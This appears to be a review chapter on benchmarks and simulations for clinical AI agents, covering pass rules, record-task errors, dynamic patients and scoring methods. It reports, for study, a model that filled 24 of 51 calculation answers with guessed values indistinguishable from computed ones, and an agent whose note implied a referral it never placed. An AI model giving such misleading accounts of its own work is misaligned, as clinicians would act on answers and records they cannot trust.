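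| Task | Requirement for a pass | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a chest X-ray report | No significant errors, by majority vote of a judge model | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Identify abnormalities on a chest CT | Every label correct | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Find knee injuries on MRI | All six answers correct | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
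| Mark the tumour on a pathology slide | Close overlap with the experts' marking | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pick out the slides that contain tumour | Exact set from eight slides | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Find planted errors in records | Every error found, without too many false alarms | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Calculate clinical values from records | Every answer correct | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
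| Predict new diagnoses from records | At least as good as a standard statistical model | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Predict cancer survival | Better than two standard models on three measures | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **All tasks** | | **43 of 75 (57.3%)** | **38 of 75 (50.7%)** | **38 of 75 (50.7%)** |

Each agent had one attempt at each task, so chance could easily explain a five-task lead. The first release of *HealthAgentBench*, in June 2026, had 54 tasks. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, passed about 42% of them. The set of tasks has changed since then, so the rise from 42% to 57% doesn't measure progress.

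The different pass rules also make it hard to compare task types. Each MRI task has six yes-or-no questions about three patients, and an agent must answer all six correctly to pass. The best agents passed about one task in five, as would an agent that got 76% of individual answers right (0.76⁶). GPT-6 Astra passed only two of the six calculation tasks, although it answered 47 of the 51 questions correctly when they came in five groups and 50 when they came all at once. The prediction tasks are more lenient, because an agent can pass by matching a standard model even if its predictions are too inaccurate to guide care.

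Some of the CT failures may be due to the labels rather than the agents. The labels come from the wording of the original radiology reports, and no radiologist independently reviewed the cases where an agent disagreed with them. Opus 5.5 failed one CT task because it rejected a single finding, a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), although it got the other five labels right.

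### How record tasks go wrong

**Malformed requests.** The original MedAgentBench agent had to write its own web requests and often got the syntax wrong. The ready-made tools were meant to prevent these errors. A correct answer can also fail because of its formatting. When a patient had no heart-rate readings for either of two periods, Chen and colleagues' agent failed the task because it returned one "−1" and the checker required two. Such failures are weak evidence about medical ability, as are the formatting errors that Zhang corrected in MedEvoEval.

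Some calculation errors in HealthAgentBench came from linking tables incorrectly or using the wrong time window. The interface can cause similar errors. Chen and colleagues limited each search to 200 results, while the checker could use up to 5,000, so the agent sometimes lacked readings it needed to answer correctly.

Patient mix-ups are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues print two example tasks with the agent's plan, and in both, the instruction names one patient and the plan names another. The paper most likely paired text from different runs, but if an agent switched patients in a hospital, a correctly calculated dose could go to the wrong person.

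An agent that ignores units can order treatment a patient doesn't need. If it is told to replace magnesium below 1.5 mg/dL and the record lists 0.7 mmol/L, it would order magnesium, even though 0.7 mmol/L is about 1.7 mg/dL and the patient needs none. HealthAgentBench tests whether agents notice unit and decimal errors already in the record. In one audit, Sonnet 5.5 found 58 of 69 planted errors, and ten of the 11 it missed were misplaced decimal points in prescriptions.

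In PhysicianBench, the most common failure in carrying out actions was describing the correct order in the note but never placing it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but didn't create one. A doctor who read only the note could assume the referral had been made.

Stopping a drug causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues' agent failed to cancel a duplicate order for heparin, a blood thinner, because it didn't infer that the benchmark required a new MedicationRequest with the status "cancelled". In FHIR, a POST request creates a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged, so a program normally has to cancel the original order by updating it with a different type of request. Following the benchmark's convention might therefore not have stopped the heparin in a real system. PhysicianBench's tools can't update existing entries either,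 so an agent could prescribe losartan for the man with the cough but couldn't directly cancel his lisinopril.

An agent can also miss a drug because of how the record stores it. When Chen and colleagues told their agent to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, it cancelled one order for ondansetron, a nausea drug, but missed another in which the drug was entered only as free text, without a drug code.

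Chen and colleagues found that in the potassium task, their agent sometimes ordered the follow-up blood test even when the potassium level was normal. They acknowledge that a person could also misread the instruction to "pair" the test with the potassium order. PhysicianBench's checking programs look for the orders that should exist, so they may miss an unnecessary one unless another checkpoint covers it.

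When Claude Opus 5 had to answer all 51 HealthAgentBench calculation questions at once, it calculated only 27 of the answers. It filled in the other 24 with the most common answers from its training examples, and only two of those were correct. It stopped after 14 minutes, although it had an hour. The guessed numbers look the same as the calculated ones in the answer file.

### What a clean sandbox leaves out

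The instructions in these benchmarks are often much clearer than a busy doctor's. Chen and colleagues note that both their tasks and the original ones spell out the conditions in detail, and many also supply the codes. A doctor may just say "go run some labs" and expect the assistant to know which ones. An agent that does well on explicit instructions could still struggle with vague ones.

The records are also simpler. The agent in *MedAgentBench v2* has no tool for reading clinical notes, so it never has to reconcile a note saying a patient stopped a drug with a medication list that shows the drug as active. PhysicianBench includes notes, but a language model rewrote them to protect privacy, which may have removed some of the inconsistencies and ambiguous abbreviations found in real notes.

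MedAgentBench's server has no security controls or access logs. A hospital limits which records each user can open and which orders they can place, and may require a doctor to sign an order before anyone acts on it. An agent there would have to recognize when it lacks permission and ask the right person. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents only propose changes to medication and leave the final decision to physicians, but their benchmark doesn't test how well an agent hands a proposal to a physician.

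Hospital systems also display alerts, for example when a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. A test without alerts could make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in practice, because an alert might stop a bad order that the test counts as a failure. It could also make the agent look more capable, because alerts can be irrelevant and an agent in a real hospital has to judge which ones to follow. It might never finish its work if it obeyed them all, but would lose their protection if it dismissed them all.

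Finally, nobody else is using the simulated record. PhysicianBench starts each task with a fresh copy of the server, and only the agent changes it. In a hospital, a nurse could give the patient potassium after the agent reads the level of 3.2 but before it places its order. The agent would then order a second dose based on an outdated result. Designers could test for this by adding a new result or another clinician's order partway through the task and seeing whether the agent checks the record again before changing it.

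## Hospitals with several agents and patients whose condition changes

In a hospital, other staff work on the same patient as the doctor, and the patient may get better or worse while they wait for results. A single consultation with a fixed case file leaves out both the other staff and the changes in the patient. Some environments include more staff, and a few let the patient's condition change over time.

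### Doctors who disagree

*AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early environment of this kind, built from 506 Chinese medical records. The patient agent has the history and symptoms. An examiner agent has the test results and reports no abnormalities if the record lacks a test. A chief physician, played by GPT-4, has the whole record and grades the doctor agent's final report.

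The environment can also use several doctor agents on one patient, with a procedure for settling their disagreements:

1. Each doctor agent interviews the patient and orders tests separately.
2. A coordinating agent, which cannot see the record, compares their findings and checks conflicting ones with the patient and the examiner.
3. The coordinator lists the points on which the doctors disagree. Each doctor then criticises the other reports and revises its own.
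4. The coordinator updates the list, and the discussion continues until no disputes remain or it reaches a limit. The coordinator then writes the final report.

The table gives the chief physician's grades, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The two doctors in the pair ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the third doctor ran on Wenxin-4.0, a Chinese model.

| | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis | Treatment plan |
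|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 69.0 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| Two doctors, no dispute procedure | 75.5 | 43.0 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Two doctors, with the procedure | 78.1 | 47.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Three doctors, with the procedure | 80.3 | 49.6 | 39.6 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4 given all the findings | supplied | supplied | 58.9 | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the second doctor. The dispute procedure added 2.5 points to the diagnosis grade and the third doctor added 1.5, but both gains are smaller than the margin of about 2.8 points on each grade.

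The second doctor may have helped mainly by collecting more evidence. When Fan and colleagues reviewed 219 cases that GPT-4 had misdiagnosed on its own, the most common fault, in 99 of them, was failing to order a necessary examination. In one case, it missed gallstones because it never ordered an abdominal ultrasound. Two doctors who interview the patient separately have two chances to order the missing test. Comparing them with one doctor who interviews the patient twice and pools the findings would show how much the discussion adds.

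The teams also named more diseases. GPT-4 alone named an average of 1.5 per patient. About 50% of these matched the record, and they covered 22% of the recorded diseases. A team of three doctors named 3.2 per patient and covered 37%, but only 40% of its answers matched. A longer list is more likely to include the right disease, but it also leaves more wrong diagnoses to rule out.

No team performed nearly as well as GPT-4 did when it was given all the findings. The conference version of *AI Hospital* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also reports a significant gap between interactive and non-interactive performance.

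### From the front desk to the team meeting

*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a patient's whole visit. The model under test first plays a triage nurse, who chooses a department, and then a specialist, who questions the patient and orders tests. Once the results arrive, the specialist can give a diagnosis and treatment plan, order more tests, search the medical literature, or call a meeting with agents from other specialties. Each clinician leaves a note for the next, so a mistake in triage can affect the rest of the visit.

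The cases come from medical journals, and GPT-OSS-120B plays every patient. Of the nine models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the whole pathway most often, in 94.9% of cases, followed by GPT-5 with 93.3%. Llama-4 Scout completed it in only 74.9%. Some models got stuck in reasoning loops or wrote tool calls in the wrong format.

Completing the visit was much easier than diagnosing the disease. GPT-5 had the best diagnostic result, but its top five diagnoses included the correct disease in only 47.4% of cases. GPT-5 chose a suitable department 75.4% of the time. Models did worst in departments such as haematology and nephrology, where patients often have vague symptoms and diagnosis depends on laboratory results.

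A simulation with more components can contradict itself in more ways. In a sample case, a patient with a lump on the scalp has four scans. The hospital record lists them all as completed, but at the next appointment the patient agent says it has had none of them. The doctor agent finds the results in the record and uses them. Another agent might have relied on the patient's account and ordered the scans again.

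### Whether more agents help

In CP-Env, GPT-5 hardly ever called a team meeting, while the less accurate GLM-4.5-Air called meetings more than any other tool. A model may call meetings because it is already doing poorly, so this difference doesn't show whether meetings help. To find out, researchers need to run the same model with and without them.

In MedEvoEval, Zhang had Qwen-Turbo play the doctor in 100 cases, either alone or with a single consultant that ran on Qwen-Turbo or Kimi-K2.5. The consultant reduced examinations per episode from 1.37 to 0.66 or 0.90, depending on its model. Neither the overall score nor the share of exactly correct diagnoses improved significantly, but 100 cases are too few to rule out a small gain.

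Doing as well with fewer examinations could be useful, but the consultant's time also costs money. MedEvoEval's utility score leaves consultations out of the turn count, so they carry no penalty. Cutting 0.71 examinations adds about 0.1 × 0.71/3 = 0.024 to the utility, and even a small penalty for each consultation could cancel that gain. In a hospital, a specialist's opinion may well cost more than the blood test it replaces.

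Improving each agent doesn't necessarily improve the team either. Chatrath and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in the MIMIC-CDM environment, where better component scores did not reliably predict the accuracy of the whole system. One possible reason is that a good diagnostic agent can still fail if the agent before it omits a finding.

These results give more support to adding an agent that collects missing evidence than to adding one that only discusses the evidence already available.

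### Three ways to change the patient's state

In most of the environments described so far, the patient's true state *s* stays fixed while the doctor agent learns about it. To add time, a designer needs a rule for the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, Δt)

Here aₜ is what the agent does and Δt is how much time passes. The rule must also apply when the agent does nothing, because an untreated patient can deteriorate. Designers can write the possible futures in advance, calculate the next state with a simulation engine, or have a language model generate it.

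With **scripted branches**, a clinician writes what happens after each important choice. This makes the medicine easy to check, and the patient changes in the same way for every agent that makes the same choices. But the number of branches grows quickly. If each of ten treatments can come early, late or never, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The clinician therefore has to merge branches, which may give a late treatment the same result as a prompt one.

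ClinEnv avoids branching by returning to the hospital's actual decision after each stage. *ClinicalMC* (2026) also divides a stay into stages from admission to discharge, each with new complaints, examinations and treatment plans.

A physiological or game engine is a program that calculates how the patient responds to treatment and delay, so it can handle many different timings without a separate script for each. However, it can only produce effects its designers included. An unusual drug that would help a real patient may do nothing in the simulation, and a patient given the expected drug may recover even if the agent has neglected everything else.

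A language model can simulate changes in a patient's condition by reading what has happened so far and writing the next vital signs, symptoms or test results. It can respond to almost any order, including ones the designer never considered. But it can also write numbers that look reasonable individually and make no sense together, or let a patient improve because the treatment sounds right. Its output can vary between runs, as a patient agent's invented answers can.

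Researchers can also learn the rule from hospital data. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) trains a model on patient records to simulate how patients' conditions change, then has the simulated patients compete for scarce hospital capacity. But doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so such a model could wrongly learn that those treatments make people worse.

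### The Wharton study

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in BodyInteract, a commercial training simulation built on a game engine. The agent received screenshots of a three-dimensional patient, video of scans and the sound of breathing through a virtual stethoscope. It used the same menus as human players to question the patient, order tests and give treatment.

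The four cases were low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in the emergency room. The agent attempted each case 60 times. Meincke and colleagues compared it with one emergency physician and 14,691 runs by medical students.

In the low blood sugar case, the patient needs fast-acting sugar and a call to the emergency services. The agent succeeded in all 60 runs, and the students in 94.9% of theirs. The agent took an average of 177 seconds, compared with 285 for the students and 263 for the physician. It chose the correct diagnosis from four options in 97% of runs, compared with 91% for the students.

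The agent's speed advantage is hard to interpret because a supporting program pressed the buttons it named, so it did not have to operate a mouse. The physician needed only six steps, about half as many as the agent. The agent's perfect record of 60 successes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

The emergency cases are more demanding. The pneumonia patient needs several tests, antibiotics, a drug for fever, oxygen and fluids, and then a handover to a lung specialist. If treatment takes too long, his heart races, his blood pressure and oxygen fall, and he stops producing urine. Students completed 78% of their pneumonia runs, 94% of their stroke runs and 52% of their heart failure runs. Across the four cases, the agent completed its runs at least as often as the students did, but it talked to the patient less than the students or the physician did.

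Meincke and colleagues also recorded how the agent's beliefs about the diagnosis changed. The agent tended to order the most informative tests first, and its confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

The comparison is narrower than the number of student runs suggests. Stroke accounts for 79% of the runs, while the low blood sugar case has only 78, by 36 users. The dataset doesn't include the students' level of training, and some users may have changed the time limit. The physician attempted each case only once, so the comparison with the physician can show differences in approach but not how often an expert succeeds.

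BodyInteract's clock keeps running while the language model generates its next action, so slow decisions can harm the patient, as they would in an emergency. A slow connection to the model could have the same effect.

### Beds, nurses and one CT scanner

The Clinical Environment Simulator adds competition between patients. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed two connected programs: a patient engine for disease and treatment, and a hospital engine for beds, staff workloads and equipment. By June 2026, the trade publication HLTH (2026) had described the simulator as a platform for testing AI tools before hospitals use them.

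In the running version of *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent is the only physician for a six-hour emergency shift, with 12 patients, four beds, six nurses and one CT scanner. Time advances in five-minute turns. A full history and examination takes the physician ten minutes, giving a standard drug takes a nurse five minutes, and a transfusion takes a nurse 20 minutes. When two patients need the same equipment, the more urgent patient goes first.

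The patient engine combines rules with a language model. Each patient at risk has a hidden deadline of 30 to 60 minutes for severe cases and 90 to 120 minutes for moderate ones. If the agent hasn't completed the required actions by then, the patient starts to deteriorate. Treatment stops the decline, but some drugs need 15 to 30 minutes to work. GPT-4.1 writes the vital signs, examination findings and test results following these rules.

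The rules prevent the language model from curing a patient instantly, but a deadline is a crude model of disease because real bleeding can become dangerous before minute 45. In an earlier validation, a physician reviewed 2,802 items and agreed with an automated plausibility checker on 92.5% of them. This supports the checker, but the 92.5% is not the share of simulated findings that were medically realistic.

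### The same order, given late

For example, a hypothetical patient arrives in shock from internal bleeding, with a hidden deadline of 45 minutes. A blood transfusion is the only action the case requires before surgery. Two doctor agents make the same diagnosis and place the same order, but one waits for clotting test results, which take 45 minutes.

| Minutes after arrival | Agent that treats first | Agent that waits |
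|---|---|---|
| 5 | Orders clotting tests | Orders clotting tests |
| 15 | Orders the transfusion | Waits for the results |
| 35 | The transfusion finishes | Still waiting |
| 45 | The deadline passes and she stays stable | She begins to deteriorate |
| 50 | The clotting results arrive | The results arrive, and the agent orders the transfusion |
| 60 | She goes to the operating room | Her vital signs cross the danger limit while the transfusion is running |
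| End state | Stable and in surgery | In intensive care after an emergency resuscitation |

The delay changes what happens to her, whereas an environment with a fixed patient would give both agents the same result for diagnosis and treatment. The delay can also harm other patients, because the resuscitation occupies the physician for 20 to 30 minutes. If a man with a brain haemorrhage arrived at minute 55 with a 30-minute deadline, his time could run out before the physician was free to examine him.

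### Right diagnosis, unfinished treatment

Yuan and colleagues ran several agents through ten shifts, with 120 patients in total. The agents included Codex and Claude Code, which are general-purpose agents made mainly for programming, and Asclepius, the team's own system, built on Claude Opus 4.6. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each patient's care from 1 to 5.

| System | Diagnosis | Required actions | Timeliness | Where the patient went next |
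|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with clinical tools and a manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

Every system scored lower on carrying out the required care than on diagnosis. In one case, Claude Code with the tools and manual correctly diagnosed a dangerously fast heart rhythm but did not order a drug to slow it. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 beats a minute and his oxygen saturation fell from 95% to 86%. Asclepius gave the drug, and the patient improved.

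The same Claude Code system also got worse as the shift went on. In the first two hours, it sent 16% of patients to their next destination after ordering at most one treatment. That share rose to 57% in the last two hours. For Asclepius, which saw the same patients in the same order, it rose only from 10% to 12%. A test with one patient per episode could not have revealed this decline.

Asclepius adds three subagents, which choose the next patient, form the diagnosis and look for missing treatments. It also has a library of clinical instructions and a manual that another agent rewrites between shifts. The subagents alone raised the average score across the four measures from 3.80 to 3.84, a difference that could be due to chance. All the additions together raised it to 4.10.

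How the agents work together may matter as much as how many there are. The full system scored 3.67 for required actions when the subagents could place orders themselves, and 3.41 when they could only advise the main agent. The score was lower partly because the main agent had to reword their advice into orders that the simulator could recognise. A hospital that requires a physician to approve every order could lose some of the benefit of letting subagents place orders directly.

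The agent that rewrote the manual had learned from six of the ten shifts. On the other four, Asclepius still scored significantly higher for required actions, by 0.63 points, but its gains in timeliness and overall score were no longer significant. Each system worked each shift only once, so some of the differences may come from random variation in the agent or the simulated patients.

GPT-4.1 also generated the patients' vital signs, so its judgements might have favoured care that fitted the assumptions about physiology built into the model. Scores from four other judge models, from three families, confirmed the gains in required actions and timeliness. But these models scored care for the same simulated patients, so their agreement cannot show whether a real patient would have responded the same way.

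## Scoring more than the diagnosis

Yuan and colleagues could tell that their agents diagnosed better than they treated only because they scored the two separately. A simpler score, the share of final diagnoses that match a reference, gives an agent full marks for naming the right disease even if it then prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. It also gives full marks for a lucky guess or a correct diagnosis made on too little evidence. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen and colleagues ranked systems by how often their diagnoses were acceptable and by how often the acceptable ones came with a safe route, and the two rankings differed.

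Designers have four main ways to score an episode, and many combine them.

| Method | What it compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic match | The final diagnosis with a reference | Wrong or vague diagnoses | Bad treatment, harm along the way, thin evidence, luck |
| End-state check | The final record with a target state | Missing or wrong orders, orders for the wrong patient | Poor reasoning or communication, errors the agent later reversed |
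| Trajectory rubric | Everything the agent said and did with a list of criteria | Skipped questions, missing treatment, poor explanations | Anything the list leaves out |
| Simulated outcome | The simulated patient's condition with a good result | Delay, neglect, the combined effect of several decisions | Effects the simulator does not model, near misses |

### Matching the diagnosis

SDBench's judge is OpenAI's o3, which receives the whole case file and a five-point scale written by physicians.

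| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis as the reference, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong |
| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or the right diagnosis alongside an unrelated one |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance, which would send the work-up in the wrong direction |
| 1 | Completely wrong, and likely to lead to harmful care |

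Nori and colleagues count a score of 4 or more as correct because the patient's care would stay largely the same. For example, a physician who wrote "bacterial endocarditis" and one who also named the species of bacteria would treat the heart infection in the same way. The scale also discourages agents from listing several diseases in the hope that one is right, since adding an unrelated disease lowers the score to 3.

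To check the judge, Microsoft's own physicians independently graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate AI system and 56 from human participants. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave as many passes as it actually did but chose the cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the judge and the physicians was 0.70 for the AI diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones.

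The lower kappa for AI diagnoses does not show that the judge is worse at marking them. The graders disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and a split of three AI and two human diagnoses reproduces both kappas. For example, suppose the physicians accepted 52 of the 56 AI diagnoses and the judge accepted 49 of those 52. They would agree on 53 of 56, or 94.6%. But two graders who accept this many diagnoses would agree 82.1% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.946 − 0.821)/(1 − 0.821) = 0.70. On the human diagnoses, most of which were wrong, agreement on 54 of 56 gives a kappa of 0.87. The samples are also small, so one more disagreement of the same kind would lower the kappa for AI diagnoses to about 0.63.

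In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict, so SDBench may slightly understate accuracy. Physicians do not always agree with each other either. Zhang found a kappa of 0.824 between two physicians who independently assessed whether the diagnosis was correct in 80 of MedEvoEval's outputs.

### Checking the final record

An end-state check uses the record rather than the agent's explanation, for example to see whether the agent switched the man with the cough from lisinopril to losartan. Two agents can take different routes to the same end state and both pass. An ordinary program can usually do the check, which avoids the errors of a judge model.

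The target has to specify what should stay the same as well as what should change. If the program checks only for losartan, an agent that also prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic will pass. Comparing the full record before and after the episode would catch the antibiotic, but it would miss an error that the agent corrected before the episode ended. An agent could order ten times the right dose and fix the order 20 minutes later, but in a real hospital a nurse might already have given the drug.

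An end-state check also needs a record that changes, and MedAgentBench's does not. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on MedAgentBench's ordering tasks, 1,000 times in total. Some orders went to an address that the server would have rejected, but the environment reported that they had succeeded, so the agent had no reason to try again.

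### Marking the whole encounter

A trajectory rubric can score what happens before the final answer. Liang and colleagues' benchmark of teaching cases, MedSP1000, has 1,638 scenarios and 24,602 criteria, about 15 per scenario. A language model copied the criteria from the peer-reviewed teaching material into a standard list, which stays the same for every doctor agent.

An episode runs as follows:

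1. The doctor agent receives the opening scenario. On each turn it submits something to say, a list of actions, and a signal for whether it has finished the current stage.
2. The speech goes to the patient agent. The actions go to a controller, which plays the rest of the clinic and returns results from the source material. If the source has no result, the controller marks the request as unsupported.
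3. When the agent signals that it has finished, the controller moves the patient to the next stage, such as a deterioration. The episode ends when no stages remain.
4. An evaluator model reads the whole trajectory and marks each criterion as met or missed.

A case's score is the share of its criteria that the agent met. The table shows three of the seven models. The categories are the six competencies that American training programmes use to assess doctors.

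| Competency | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Baichuan-M3 (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 67.7% | 62.9% | 47.9% |
| Professionalism | 66.6% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Working within the health system | 56.7% | 48.6% | 27.1% |
| Communication | 56.2% | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 53.4% | 53.7% | 33.6% |
| Learning and improvement | 25.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| **All criteria pooled** | **60.4%** | **57.4%** | **40.0%** |
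| **Average of the six competencies** | **54.4%** | **52.1%** | **34.9%** |

Every model missed the criteria for learning and improvement more often than those for any other competency. Liang and colleagues suggest that these criteria require an agent to admit an error or recognise the limits of its knowledge without being prompted. This competency has few criteria, so it barely affects the pooled score. Weighting all six competencies equally lowers GPT-5.5's score by six points.

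A rubric can detect problems that a diagnostic score misses, as one prenatal visit shows. GPT-5.5 asked the patient in detail about how much fish she ate and what kind, then warned her about mercury and told her to keep canned tuna to a "moderate amount". The patient asked how many cans that meant and how to check whether the local trout were safe, but the encounter ended without an answer to either question. GPT-5.5 met 5 of the rubric's 12 criteria.

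The same case shows how a rubric can be too literal. GPT-5.5 lost a mark for not asking what proportion of the patient's fish was wild-caught. The patient had already said how often she ate her own trout and how often she ate fish from the shop, so a doctor could have worked out the proportion.

The marking may also be biased, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the results, played the patient and the controller, and was itself one of the models tested, coming third with 56.6%. Marking the same trajectories with a judge from another model family would show whether it favoured its own answers. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 completed runs, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. But those ratings covered the simulation as well as the marking, so we can't tell from them how many individual marks were wrong.

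MedSP1000 also does not deduct points for unnecessary questions or tests, so a longer encounter gives the agent more chances to meet a criterion without penalty. For most models, scores rose with the length of the encounter. Liang and colleagues attribute this to more thorough investigation, which is probably part of the explanation, but the scoring rule does not separate useful questions and tests from unnecessary ones.

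Programs can score some parts of a trajectory without a judge. In *ClinVerse*, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the patient's undisclosed information the doctor agent obtained, with more credit for facts that matter more to the diagnosis. They say their scores measure how well the agent collects and uses evidence, not whether every decision was clinically the best one.

### Scoring what happens to the patient

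An environment whose patient changes over time can score the patient's final condition. This score reflects the combined effect of many decisions, including delays that no single criterion covers. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) uses a related method that limits the number of actions and moves the patient forward only when an action meets hidden prerequisites. An agent that understands the case but acts in the wrong order will make little progress.

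Some scores are judgments of the agent's plan, even though they appear to measure outcomes. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains agents in simulated consultations, acknowledges that its simulator does not model the effects of treatment. Instead, a rating model compares the agent's diagnosis, management plan and notes with the scenario. The Clinical Environment Simulator does change the patient's condition, but Yuan and colleagues' reported scores also come from a judge model.

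Outcomes can also hide near misses. If a bleeding patient has a hidden deadline of 45 minutes, an agent that finishes the transfusion at minute 25 and one that finishes at minute 44 both leave her stable. A rubric with a time limit could record that the second agent had only one minute to spare.

### One number and its weights

Designers who want a single ranking have to decide how much each kind of performance is worth. MedEvoEval's utility score makes the choice explicit:

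U = 0.6S − 0.2(T/10) − 0.1(E/3) − 0.1R

As before, S is the quality of the final answer, T the number of turns, E the number of tests and R the share of tests with no result. The diagnosis counts for 50% of S, the supporting evidence for 30% and the management plan for 20%. Failed actions count as turns.

The table works through the formula for two models, using their averages over the same 80 cases.

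| | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, 0.6S | 0.6 × 0.622 = 0.373 | 0.6 × 0.579 = 0.347 |
| Turns, 0.2(T/10) | 0.2 × 0.4463 = 0.089 | 0.2 × 0.5725 = 0.115 |
| Tests, 0.1(E/3) | 0.1 × 2.225/3 = 0.074 | 0.1 × 2.575/3 = 0.086 |
| Tests with no result, 0.1R | 0.1 × 0.050 = 0.005 | 0.1 × 0.192 = 0.019 |
| **Utility** | **0.205** | **0.128** |

GLM-5 leads by 0.077, but only a third of that lead comes from better answers. The rest comes from taking fewer turns, ordering fewer tests, and ordering fewer tests that returned nothing.

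Different weights can change the ranking. Under the standard formula, Kimi-K2.5 is well ahead of Qwen3.5, which scores 0.036. Zhang also tried weights of 0.5 for quality, 0.1 for turns, 0.3 for tests and 0.1 for tests with no result. With these weights, Qwen3.5 scores 0.018 and Kimi-K2.5 scores −0.044 because Qwen3.5 orders about a third as many tests, even though its answers are much worse (an S of 0.378 against 0.579). GLM-5 stays first under all five sets of weights that Zhang tried.

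The standard weights also reward agents for stopping early. An agent that answers without asking questions or ordering tests has a utility of 0.6S. It would need an S of only 0.34, little more than half of GLM-5's, to match GLM-5's utility. Zhang acknowledges that composite scores reflect value choices, and reports the components separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Penalties and hard failures

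A weighted score can also treat a dangerous error as a small loss. MedEvoEval scores the management plan by counting the expected points that the agent included, subtracting one for each unsafe point, and dividing by the number expected. The result cannot fall below zero. Suppose an agent gives a perfect diagnosis, perfect evidence and all four expected parts of the plan, but adds a drug that could kill the patient. The plan scores (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and S is

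0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95

Zhang's program also lowers the diagnosis grade if the plan differs seriously from the expected one. A drop of one grade would reduce S to 0.825, still above the pass mark of 0.7. In the utility score, the agent could make up for the lethal drug by ordering two fewer tests.

Rubrics with equal weights have the same problem. In a stroke case from MedSP1000, GPT-5.5 met 23 of 25 criteria (92%). It lost marks for giving 20 mg of a blood-pressure drug when the checklist specified 10 mg, and for not explaining the risks and alternatives before giving alteplase, which dissolves clots. An agent that gave alteplase without looking at the CT scan could kill a patient who has a brain haemorrhage. It might lose one mark for the scan and one for the decision to treat, and would also score 92%.

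A penalty subtracts points for an error, so good performance elsewhere can compensate for it, while a hard failure removes all credit for the episode. Chatrath and colleagues use both in CliniCARE-Bench, where a prohibited shortcut subtracts points on a weighted rubric and also cancels the credit for a correct verdict.

Hard failures suit errors that nothing else in the episode could excuse. They work less well for long lists of minor faults, because an agent that broke one unimportant rule would score the same as one that endangered the patient. They also let a single mistake by the judge fail a whole episode. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each prohibition, an agent that behaves perfectly would fail about 18% of episodes with 20 prohibitions (1 − 0.99²⁰). To catch these mistakes, a physician could review each apparent hard failure before it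 counts.

An average over many cases can hide even hard failures. An agent that handles 99 patients perfectly and makes a fatal error with the hundredth averages 99%. Reporting the number of fatal errors next to the average would keep them visible.

### Running the same case again

A single run cannot show whether an agent would treat the same patient the same way again. Researchers use two measures of success across repeated runs. For a given case, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do.

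Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first has an 80% chance of success on every case, while the second always succeeds on 80% of the cases and always fails on the rest.

| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every case | 80% | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |
| Always right or always wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |

pass@k makes the first agent look better, although it could fail on any patient, and a patient does not normally get three attempts at treatment. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of long healthcare workflows, runs each task three times and treats pass^3 as the meaningful measure of reliability, because the work has to succeed for each individual. It also takes a majority of three votes from its judge, so that one erratic mark does not decide the result.

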